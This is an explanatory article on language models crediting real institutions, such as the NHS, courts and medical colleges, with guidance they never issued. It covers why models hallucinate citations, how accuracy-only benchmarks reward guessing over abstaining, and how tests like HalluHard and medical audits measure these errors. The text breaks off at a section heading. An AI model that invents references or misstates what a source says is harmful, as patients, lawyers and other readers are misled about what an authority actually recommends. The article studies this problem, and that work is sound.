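# False References to Real Institutions by Language Models

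## What a false attribution is and how a model comes to make one

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes credit a real institution with advice, rulings or rules that it never issued. In a test of chatbots that the BBC published in February 2025, Google's Gemini wrote that the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system, warns people against taking up vaping and tells smokers to find another way to quit. The NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit smoking (Owen, 2025). A smoker who trusted Gemini's answer would have rejected a method that the NHS endorses, believing that the NHS advised against it.

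A false attribution is a statement by a model that a real institution said, ruled or recommended something it did not. The vaping sentence is an example. It names no leaflet, web page or date, so a reader can check it only by going to the source of record, where an institution officially publishes its decisions. The NHS uses its website for this, and a court uses the docket, the official register of filings and orders in a case.

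### The four parts of an attribution

A fuller attribution has four parts: the institution, the document, a locator (a date, page or paragraph number) and the content. Any one of them can be false while the other three are true. Suppose that a medical college, College A, issued a guideline on some drug in 2016 with a starting dose of 10 mg, and replaced it in 2023 with a guideline whose section 4 gives 5 mg. A model's answer could then go wrong in these ways:

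| Model's output | False part | Type |
|---|---|---|
| College A's 2023 guideline, under College B's name: 5 mg | Institution | Wrong institution |
| A 2024 safety notice from College A, which never issued one: 5 mg | Document | Invented document |
| College A's 2023 guideline, section 9: 5 mg | Locator | Wrong locator |
| College A's 2023 guideline, section 4: 20 mg | Content | Invented content |
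| College A recommends 10 mg, with the 2016 guideline as reference | None, except the present tense | Superseded guidance presented as current |

The first three rows give the correct dose, so anyone who checks only the model's medical facts will accept all three.

An invented document is a cited guideline, ruling, notice or paper that does not exist, though the citation often includes real details. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique. The model cited a nonexistent article, complete with four authors, a journal, a volume, an issue and a page range. Some of the authors' names, the opening of the title and the journal name belong to separate real publications, and the other details are invented.

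Invented content is a claim, quotation or number credited to a real document that does not contain it. It is harder to spot than an invented reference because the reference itself is correct. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) test models by asking them to cite a source for each factual claim. For every claim, their system checks separately whether the reference exists with the right details and whether it supports what the model took from it. In one of their examples, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing models, but said it covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper stresses that the answers to its questions should not change over time.

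Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that the BBC's reviewers also found quotations that the chatbots had altered or that were missing from the cited article. Sometimes an answer applies the source's claim too broadly. ChatGPT and Perplexity both described rises in the energy price cap as covering the whole United Kingdom, although the BBC articles they cited made clear that the cap did not apply in Northern Ireland. An old page can also lead to a false account of the present. Tobitt describes how Microsoft's Copilot, asked for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, relied on a single BBC live page from 2022. Answers based on superseded guidance go wrong in the same way, because every part of the reference may be accurate while the answer still misleads readers about what the institution now recommends.

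The definition excludes wrong answers that name no source. The consumer organisation Which? found Meta's AI advising against vaping as a way to quit smoking, contrary to NHS recommendations. If the answer did not mention the NHS, it was bad advice with the same practical effect as Gemini's, but it did not falsely attribute that advice to the NHS. The definition also excludes deliberate forgery. A forger knows that the document is false and means someone to believe it, whereas none of the mechanisms described below requires any intention to deceive.

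Researchers usually call a model's plausible but unsupported statements hallucinations, but they define the term differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Fan and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if neither the model's training nor the documents it was given support it, and they deliberately exclude errors that come from stale training data. If a model gives College A's old dose of 10 mg as current, that is a hallucination under the first definition but may not be under the second. The correct dose attributed to an invented notice is a hallucination under the second definition, though a grader who checks only the dose would mark it right. Two studies of the same answers can therefore report different rates solely because they define or grade hallucinations differently.

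### Why the form of a citation is easier to learn than its facts

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To write, the model selects a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Neither training nor writing involves looking anything up. The training text also has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

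Some things are easier to learn this way than others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the work of Kalai and colleagues, illustrates the difference with pet photographs. A program given millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog" can learn to sort them. If the labels are instead each pet's birthday, it will always make errors, however advanced it is, because nothing in the picture predicts the date. Similarly, a language model can learn spelling and bracket matching because they follow consistent patterns, but it will make errors on rare, arbitrary facts that no pattern predicts.

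In a citation, the order of the elements, the brackets around the year and the typical style of a guideline's title recur across an enormous number of documents, but the page range belongs to only one article. A model can therefore produce well-formed references long before it can get the details right.

Niimi's main experiment supports this for academic papers, though it did not test institutions' own documents. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, to suggest five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and to leave blank any field it was uncertain about. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a proxy for how often the paper's details appear in training text. On a scale from 0 (invented) to 2 (fully correct), references in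 the more-cited half averaged 1.245 and those in the less-cited half 0.725. Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced bibliographic records almost word for word.

The model also needed more repetition to learn some parts of a reference than others. Titles and first authors needed the least, journals and numbers needed far more, and the year of publication was essentially not learned. These results come from one model and 100 references, and a citation count is only a rough guide to what is in the training text. Still, if guidelines and rulings behave like papers, a model should need far less repetition to get an institution's name and a plausible title right than to get the paragraph number or date right, and wrong locators should be common even when the document is real.

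Kalai and colleagues turned the birthday point into a theorem. Take all the plausible statements a model could produce, and let V be the number that are valid and E the number that are errors. Now use the model as a sorter. Draw statements from a mixture, half of it true text from the training distribution and half errors picked at random, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The share that comes out on the wrong side is the misclassification rate, and the theorem relates it to the errors in the model's own writing:

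error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training distribution. Training by next-word prediction tends to make δ small.

The bound follows from the two ways the sorter can fail. It can pass an error, which happens when the model gives that error a high probability and is therefore likely to write it. It can also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. If the model is well calibrated, the missing probability must be on other statements below the cutoff, and where errors greatly outnumber valid statements, nearly all of it is on errors. Birthdays meet this condition because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Docket numbers and paragraph numbers seem to meet it too.

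A second result gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. The minimum is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, whose estimator uses the share of a sample seen only once to estimate how much has not been seen at all. By the same argument, models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text repeats them constantly.

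The floor applies even if the training text contains no mistakes, but it does not apply to every possible model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce falsehoods. This helps, but the resulting models are still far from a program that admits when it has no answer, and that gap needs explaining.

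### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues answer that the field grades its models like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with probability p of being right therefore averages p points by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even at 1 in 365. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, the standard tests developers use to compare models, were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers on a scale, but it may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

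OpenAI published a comparison of two of its own 2025 models on SimpleQA that shows how much such a score can hide:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points, at the price of nearly three times as many false answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

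p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p − t, which is positive exactly when p > t. A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, though its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9.

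With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer and their answers held fixed, OpenAI's o4-mini averages −2.01 points a question and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages −0.56. Both would have scored higher by declining every question. gpt-5-thinking-mini moves ahead of o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 of a point. o4-mini ranked first on accuracy, despite making more errors, only because accuracy doesn't penalize errors.

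*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument and adds an experiment. Four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) each answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with and without a safeguard that had the model produce two independent answers and abstain if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who chooses by accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the safeguard out.

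The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain how much of today's hallucination it explains. OpenAI itself grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their influence is indirect, because people use evaluation scores to choose data, methods and finished models. The experiment shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not that any developer acted on it, and o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini differ in more than their readiness to guess. Access to search does not remove the incentive, because under the same grading guessing is still the best choice when a search finds no clear answer.

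This grading bears fairly directly on false attributions, although the benchmarks do not test for them specifically. If a model is asked which section of a guideline sets a dose and does not know the section number, it earns no credit for saying so, but a guess might be right.

### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

Models do decline some questions, and interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, has begun to show how. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that this model refuses by default. A set of "can't answer" features is active for any question unless features that respond to familiar people and things suppress it. The model therefore answers a question about the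 basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model fairly consistently produced the claim that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when the name is familiar to the model but the fact is missing. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It falsely attributed to him "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name a paper. In the Karpathy case, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model eventually declined to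 name a paper.

Later work indicates that the picture of a single switch that a known name turns off is too simple, at least for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined two features in that model that Ferrando and colleagues had published in 2025, one for known entities and one for unknown entities. Pushing the unknown-entity feature far beyond its normal range made the model abstain, as the earlier work had found. But copying a feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one produced only a small fraction of the normal difference in abstention. The interventions in such experiments are often much stronger than anything that occurs in ordinary use, so they may force a behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. Familiarity may still matter through other signals, and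 Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, so the result may not apply to it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models decide whether to answer, using questions that have no answer or whose supporting text lacks one. For ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they measured how strongly the model favoured the opening of an answer over the opening of an "I don't know" before it produced its first word. The favoured opening matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The measure also separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models had usable information about when to abstain. Even so, they favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those that favoured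 abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse this. The errors therefore seem to come more from a late, weak signal to abstain than from the lack of one.

None of these experiments used institutions. Che and Li used basketball players, films, cities and songs, and Anthropic's examples were people. It is therefore an inference that the name of the NHS or a supreme court can switch off a refusal as Karpathy's name did. The inference is reasonable because such names are common in training text while most of what the bodies publish is not, and it would fit the finding that models abstain more on wholly invented items than on obscure real ones. But many websites also copy the best-known guidance from famous bodies, and repetition makes content easier to learn. The risk should be greatest where the name is common and the document is rare, and a proper test would vary the two separately.

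Gemini's sentence about vaping doesn't show how a model comes to make a false attribution. Neither Owen nor Tobitt explains how Gemini produced it. The BBC had asked the chatbots to use its articles where possible, so Gemini may have misstated a page it had just retrieved.

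## Measuring how often a model does it

Published error rates for the same model can differ almost a hundredfold. According to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations. On HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, 74.0% of the same model's claims failed when it answered questions about medical guidelines without web search. Both figures can be right, because the questions differed and HalluHard also required a citation for every factual claim and failed any claim that the cited source did not fully support.

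A model's failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of things checked, and every step of a test affects one or the other. HalluHard is a good example because Fan and colleagues published many of their prompts and two of its four subjects concern what institutions have issued. It has 950 seed questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on medical guidelines, 250 on research papers and 200 on coding.

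### Choosing the questions

Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from a set that Magesh and colleagues had used to test commercial legal research tools. A model wrote the other 50 from past California bar exams. For medicine, the researchers downloaded guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and used GPT-5-mini to turn them into exam-style questions. These guidelines were probably old enough to be in every tested model's training data, so failures are hard to attribute to the material being too new.

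HalluHard's medical rate covers citations of every kind. One medical question, for example, asks for a discussion of a class of cancer drugs "according to authoritative guidelines" without naming an institution, so a model can cite a guideline, a journal article or a textbook. The legal rate is more specific to institutions' own documents, since most citations in legal answers should be to rulings, statutes and constitutional provisions.

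The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the kind of document cited. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator marked every mention of a law or a precedent in models' exam answers and judged whether it was hallucinated, counting quotations that contradicted the original as hallucinations. The rate was 14.8% for laws and 66.9% for precedents. At those rates, the same models would have an overall rate of about 41% on an exam where they cited the two equally often, but 20% on one where they cited nine laws for every precedent.

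Rarity also affects how often models give false answers, but the rate does not simply rise as the subject gets more obscure. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but little known (the papers had fewer than 50 citations) and others invented by the researchers. Both sets of questions used the same templates. Models declined more often when the item was invented and gave more false answers when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title is absent from the training text, whereas an obscure real one appears just enough to give a guess some chance of being right.

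None of those questions asked what an institution had recommended or ruled. If the same pattern holds for guidelines, asking only about made-up ones will make a model look more reliable than it is, and asking about a real guideline from a small specialist society will be a harder test. The format of the question also affects the result, as models declined far more often on these short questions than in HalluHard's long, open-ended answers.

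### Asking for citations and fixing the settings

Every legal question in HalluHard comes with an instruction to cite authorities down to the page or paragraph in each sentence that relies on one. This makes the answers checkable, but page and paragraph numbers are probably among the hardest parts of a reference for a model to learn. Someone who asks a chatbot a casual question will get fewer references, and so fewer wrong ones, but may get more attributions without a reference, like Gemini's sentence about the NHS and vaping. A tester has to decide which kind of use the rate should describe, or measure both.

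Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, barely changed the results. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 85.6% of medical claims at temperature 0 and 84.7% at temperature 1. Reasoning effort, the amount of working a model does before it answers, mattered for one model but not for another. On legal cases, Opus 4.5 failed on between 44.7% and 46.2% of claims at every level tested, while GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. A published failure rate for GPT-5.2 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the reasoning effort.

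Conversation length is another setting. In HalluHard, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers, making three turns in all. Failure rates rose from turn to turn in law, medicine and research, but fell in coding, apparently because the follow-ups there narrowed the task. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. On the research questions, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model.

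That is some support, but another possible explanation is that the later questions are harder, since the model playing the user is instructed to ask specific follow-ups about precedents, cases or principles. Asking the model the third question in a fresh conversation would help separate the two effects. The follow-ups also depend on what each model has just written, so no two models get quite the same questions after the first turn.

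### Extracting claims and choosing what to divide by

Next, the tester has to break each answer into claims that can be checked separately. Fan and colleagues use a model for this, with instructions to extract a legal claim only if it names an authority and states what that authority holds. The model skips statements of uncertainty and citations that support nothing in particular. Fan and colleagues then sample five claims from each answer. To limit costs, they ran 100 of the 250 seed questions in each of the three citation-based subjects, so each model's rate in a subject is based on at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims.

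Under these rules, an extractor that looks for references would probably miss "The NHS warns against vaping" because it cites no document. Sampling a fixed number of claims also fails to account for the length of an answer. A model that writes twice as much at the same failure rate gives its reader twice as many false claims but gets the same score.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tests models on 510 contracts. These are not institutions' documents, but the arithmetic would be the same for guidelines. When content errors were counted only among the clauses a model had correctly detected, gemini-3-flash had the lowest error rate of four models, at 50.9%. When fabricated clauses were also included, it had the highest, at 65.5%, and gpt-5.2 had the lowest, at 62.4%.

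### Checking that the reference exists

Two tests of whether a reference exists can give very different results. HalluHard's legal test requires the names, volume, first page, court, year and any page or paragraph given in a citation to match a real record. A reference fails if any detail is wrong or if the citation is too vague to identify a single document. A real ruling cited with the wrong page number counts the same as a ruling that never existed, so HalluHard's failure rate doesn't measure how often models invent documents.

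*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more lenient test for academic citations. Its software searches bibliographic databases and then the web for the cited title. It accepts the citation if the best match is more than 90% similar, so a long title can differ by a word or two. Citations with the wrong authors, year or page numbers still pass.

For Niimi's 100 GPT-4.1 references, the failure rate is 17% if a reference only has to correspond to a real paper and 85% if every detail has to be right. In an audit of language models in neurocritical care, the rate also depends on the definition, ranging from 28.3% to 55.0%.

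A strict rule suits a court filing, where a wrong page number wastes the judge's time and casts doubt on the rest of the filing, but a mistyped page range hardly matters to a patient asking about a dose. It is best to report errors in each part of a reference separately, so that readers can apply their own standards.

### Checking the content

Once a reference passes, the next step is to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim. At HalluHard's scale, a language model called a judge model does this. Fan and colleagues built theirs on GPT-5-mini. For each claim, it plans and runs up to five web searches, fetches full pages and PDFs, picks out about 1,500 words of the most relevant text, and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. An older method called SAFE uses only the snippets in search results, so it can reject a true claim when the supporting passage is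 deeper in the document.

The standard is again strict, because a claim with several parts fails even if the source supports all but one of them. Perhaps few human authors meet that standard either. In *Med-V1* (2026), a small judge model checked the citations in 6,152 clinical guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025. It rated 24.4% of the citations as strongly supported by their source and 29.8% as partially supported. Reviewers confirmed only 32 cases in which the cited article contradicted the guideline. The judge may have been harsh, and its labels differ from HalluHard's. But a model's 30% failure rate means little without the rate for careful human writers under the same rule, which HalluHard does not report.

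The results for legal cases and medical guidelines, as the percentage of checked claims that failed on either the reference or the content, were:

| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 48.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 |
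| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.1 |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 70.0 | 95.0 |

Larger and newer models generally did better. Web search cut Opus 4.5's medical failures by about two thirds but its legal failures by only about a quarter, and it did not help GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases. The reason is unclear, but the judge may be partly responsible. Its most common mistake on legal references was to reject a real citation because its own search had not found the evidence. Such errors would keep the measured legal failure rate up no matter how good the model became.

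For the research questions, which mostly concern academic papers, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately:

| Model | Reference failed | Content failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

In the published legal prompt, a claim that fails on its reference automatically fails on content too. If the research figures follow the same rule, subtracting the first column from the second gives the share of all claims that misreport a real source. For GPT-5.2-thinking, this share is 45.7% without search and 45.2% with it. Search removed most of the bad references but barely changed this share. As a share of claims with a sound reference, misreporting fell from 64% to 48%, because many more references were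 sound. For Opus 4.5, misreporting fell by both measures.

Some of the difference between the two models may come from what they cited. With search on, Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. An accurate summary of an encyclopedia page scores well on HalluHard, but it is less useful to a doctor who wanted to know what the guideline says.

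### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling some 120 claims from ten answers, and Fan and colleagues compared the automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on:

| Comparison | Agreement on reference | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
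| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All these claims came from the research questions. On 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content verdicts. The annotator reviewed decisions the judge had already made, which may have encouraged agreement. Fan and colleagues report no such check for medical guidelines, so the 29.2% in the table depends on the judge reading guidelines about as well as papers.

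Agreement figures do not distinguish false alarms from misses. If 12% of content verdicts are wrong, the true rate behind a reported 29% could be anywhere from about 17%, if all the errors are false alarms, to about 41%, if they are all misses. The judge made both kinds of error, sometimes requiring the exact words of the source and sometimes accepting a loose paraphrase, so the true rate is probably nearer the middle of that range.

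Judge errors do the most damage when real errors are rare. Take a judge that wrongly flags 10% of sound claims and misses 10% of false ones. If 5% of claims are false, it will flag

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

and only about a third of its flags will be right. If 85% of claims are false, it will flag 78%, which is a fair estimate. A tester who has measured both error rates on a human-labelled sample can correct for them:

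true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

For the first example this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%.

This problem occurs in real audits. Xu and colleagues also ran their citation checker on 2.2 million references in 56,381 published computer-science papers, where very few references are invented. It flagged 2,530 references. A team of 16 worked for about a month and confirmed 739 of them (29%) as invalid.

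*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar result for the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. An automatic checker flagged 606 supposed errors in answers produced under four experimental conditions. On review, 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were the checker's mistakes, and 87 reflected differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. Many flags concerned the same item. Of the 160 distinct items, 59 were true hallucinations. Items flagged under all four conditions were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for those flagged under only one, so human reviewers can use repeated flags to decide what to read first.

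As models improve, a judge that was accurate enough to measure a rate of 80% may be too inaccurate to measure a rate of 2%.

### Putting an interval on the rate

Small tests are easy to over-interpret. Suppose a hospital checks 60 references from a chatbot and finds none invented. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of that result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 5%. When no invented references are found, dividing 3 by the number checked approximates this limit, which here gives 3/60 = 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 references with none invented.

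The second calculation converts a rate per claim into a rate per answer. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with ten claims contains at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The share of answers that contain an error depends on whether errors occur independently. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong and each answer makes ten claims. If errors always came together, so that a bad answer was wrong in all ten claims, only 5% of answers would contain one. If no answer had more than one error, the figure would be 50%. In the GPT-5.2 Thinking results that Aigazine reported, 0.8% of claims were wrong, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. Readers who rely on whole answers need the rate per response.

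References from one answer are in fact unlikely to be independent. A model that misremembers a ruling may cite it for several propositions, and GPT-5.2's 1,267 legal claims without reasoning rested on only 647 different references. Wrong references also return in later turns. A common adjustment is to replace the number of claims, n, with a smaller effective number:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

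Here m is the number of claims from each answer or conversation, and ρ is the correlation between those claims, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all right or all wrong together).

The published HalluHard table has no confidence intervals, but they can be estimated. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search on medical guidelines is 29.2%. Assuming the full 1,500 claims, the 95% margin would be about 2.3 percentage points either way if the claims were independent. But they come from 100 conversations with 15 claims each. With ρ at 0.2, a guess for illustration, the effective number is 1,500 / 3.8, or about 395, and the margin grows to 4.5 points. By the same calculation, if the hospital's 60 references came from 12 answers with five references each, they are equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the clean result rules out only rates above about 9%.

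With these margins, the drop in Opus 4.5's medical failures is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.2-thinking's rise from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal cases could be chance, because the margin on that difference would be about 3.4 points even if every claim were independent. There is therefore no good evidence that search made the model worse. A tester with the raw data can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole conversations at random many times and recalculating the rate each time, which gives an interval that reflects any clustering.

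### How much rates vary, and where they stand now

No single figure can describe all language models. In the largest survey of invented academic citations, Xu and colleagues had 13 models produce 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science. The share that matched no real title ranged from 14.23% for the best model to 94.93% for the worst, and rates also varied substantially between fields. False alarms can explain very little of these rates, because only 0.4% of citations in real papers failed to match under the same similarity threshold.

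*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces research on made-up citations to Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Later studies in radiology, psychiatry and rehabilitation reported rates from 20% to 70%. All of these figures are for citations in general. They go out of date quickly, and each depends on the model, subject and prompt tested, so it may not apply to other uses of AI.

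The newest models in HalluHard's table came out in December 2025, so it is about a year behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, covers a more recent model. OpenAI tested it on conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported factual errors. GPT-6 Astra gave substantially fewer responses containing any error than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported error.

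OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the absolute rates do not describe ordinary use. The comparison may also slightly favour GPT-6 Astra. If some of the conversations were chosen because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on them, a different model would tend to do better on those even if it were no more accurate overall. The improvement is probably real, given the trend across earlier models, but the test does not measure how often GPT-6 Astra credits a regulator or a medical college with something it never issued.

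### What a test of institutional attributions would need

No published benchmark appears to separately measure how often models invent statements and credit them to a named real institution. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) uses documents from bodies such as the Japanese Circulation Society and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it tests whether models recognise and follow guidelines, and a model could follow a guideline perfectly while crediting it to the wrong body.

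The cardiology study comes closest to measuring this. Of its 59 confirmed errors, six (10.2%) were fabricated attributions, and about two thirds were wrong numerical thresholds or misstatements of a recommendation's strength or logic. With only six cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and it is a share of errors, not of answers. A wrong threshold credited to the society's guideline also falsely attributes invented content to the society, so counting only the errors labeled as fabricated attributions understates the problem.

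A dedicated benchmark would need a complete, dated archive of what each institution had published, including withdrawn versions. Showing that an institution never said something is much harder than showing that a guideline contains a sentence, because a failed web search may only mean that the search was poor. The builders would have to limit the test to institutions for which such an archive is possible. A supreme court or a drug regulator might qualify, but a large health service with thousands of changing web pages would be difficult to include.

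The questions should vary the fame of the institution and the rarity of the document separately. Some should ask about matters on which the institution has published nothing, so that the right answer is that no such guidance exists. Others should ask about guidance whose outdated version is easy to find. Measuring the effect of the name would also require a second version of each question that asks for the same medical or legal fact without mentioning the institution.

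Only half the prompts should ask for citations, and the extractor must pick up bare attributions as well as formal references. Testers should score the institution, document, locator and content separately and report refusals alongside those scores, or a model could score well by refusing everything. People would need to check a sample of the claims the judge passed as well as those it flagged. The remaining obstacle is sample size, because showing that a model's rate is below 1% for just one combination of institution and document type would take about 300 independent answers with no false attributions.

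## Medical guidance and drug doses: what audits have found

Several medical audits have checked chatbots' references one by one. Most count bad references of every kind together, and few note which institution a reference names. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, tested nine chatbots on questions that patients ask about surgery, such as the symptoms of appendicitis and the risks of gallbladder removal. On 20 August 2025 they asked each chatbot six questions twice, adding "Please provide references" the second time. The 108 answers contained 1,249 references. The three clinicians called a reference hallucinated if it was fabricated, nonexistent or irrelevant.

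| Chatbot | References per answer, unasked | References per answer, when asked | Hallucinated, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 10.7 | 14.3 | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4.2 | 10% |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | 0 | 4.7 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3 | 11.0 | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 33.6% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 0% |
| Perplexity Research | 31.0 | 46.0 | 0% |
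| Perplexity Search | 9.3 | 17.7 | 0% |

All the hallucinated references came from the four chatbots that gave references only when asked. Differences in web search probably explain this, though Sidhu and colleagues do not report the search settings. A chatbot that looks up pages before it answers already has links to cite, whereas one that answers from memory has to generate its references afterwards.

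The figure for Grok 3 is uncertain because its six answers contained only 29 references. Even if the errors were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Across all nine chatbots, about 2% of references were hallucinated, but that share is misleadingly low because more than a third of the references came from Perplexity Research, which hallucinated none.

The Royal College of Surgeons of England, which publishes the journal, announced the results in April 2026. The headline of its announcement, *More than a third of medical references generated by some AI platforms* (2026), says that these references "may be fabricated". The paper's definition also covers irrelevant references, so some of Grok 3's 34% may be real pages on the wrong subject.

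Sidhu and colleagues found made-up web addresses credited to the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, but did not report how many. They also did not check whether the real sources supported the answers. Real references can also be poor ones. ChatGPT-5 invented very few references, but it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers and had the lowest average score for source quality.

### References from memory

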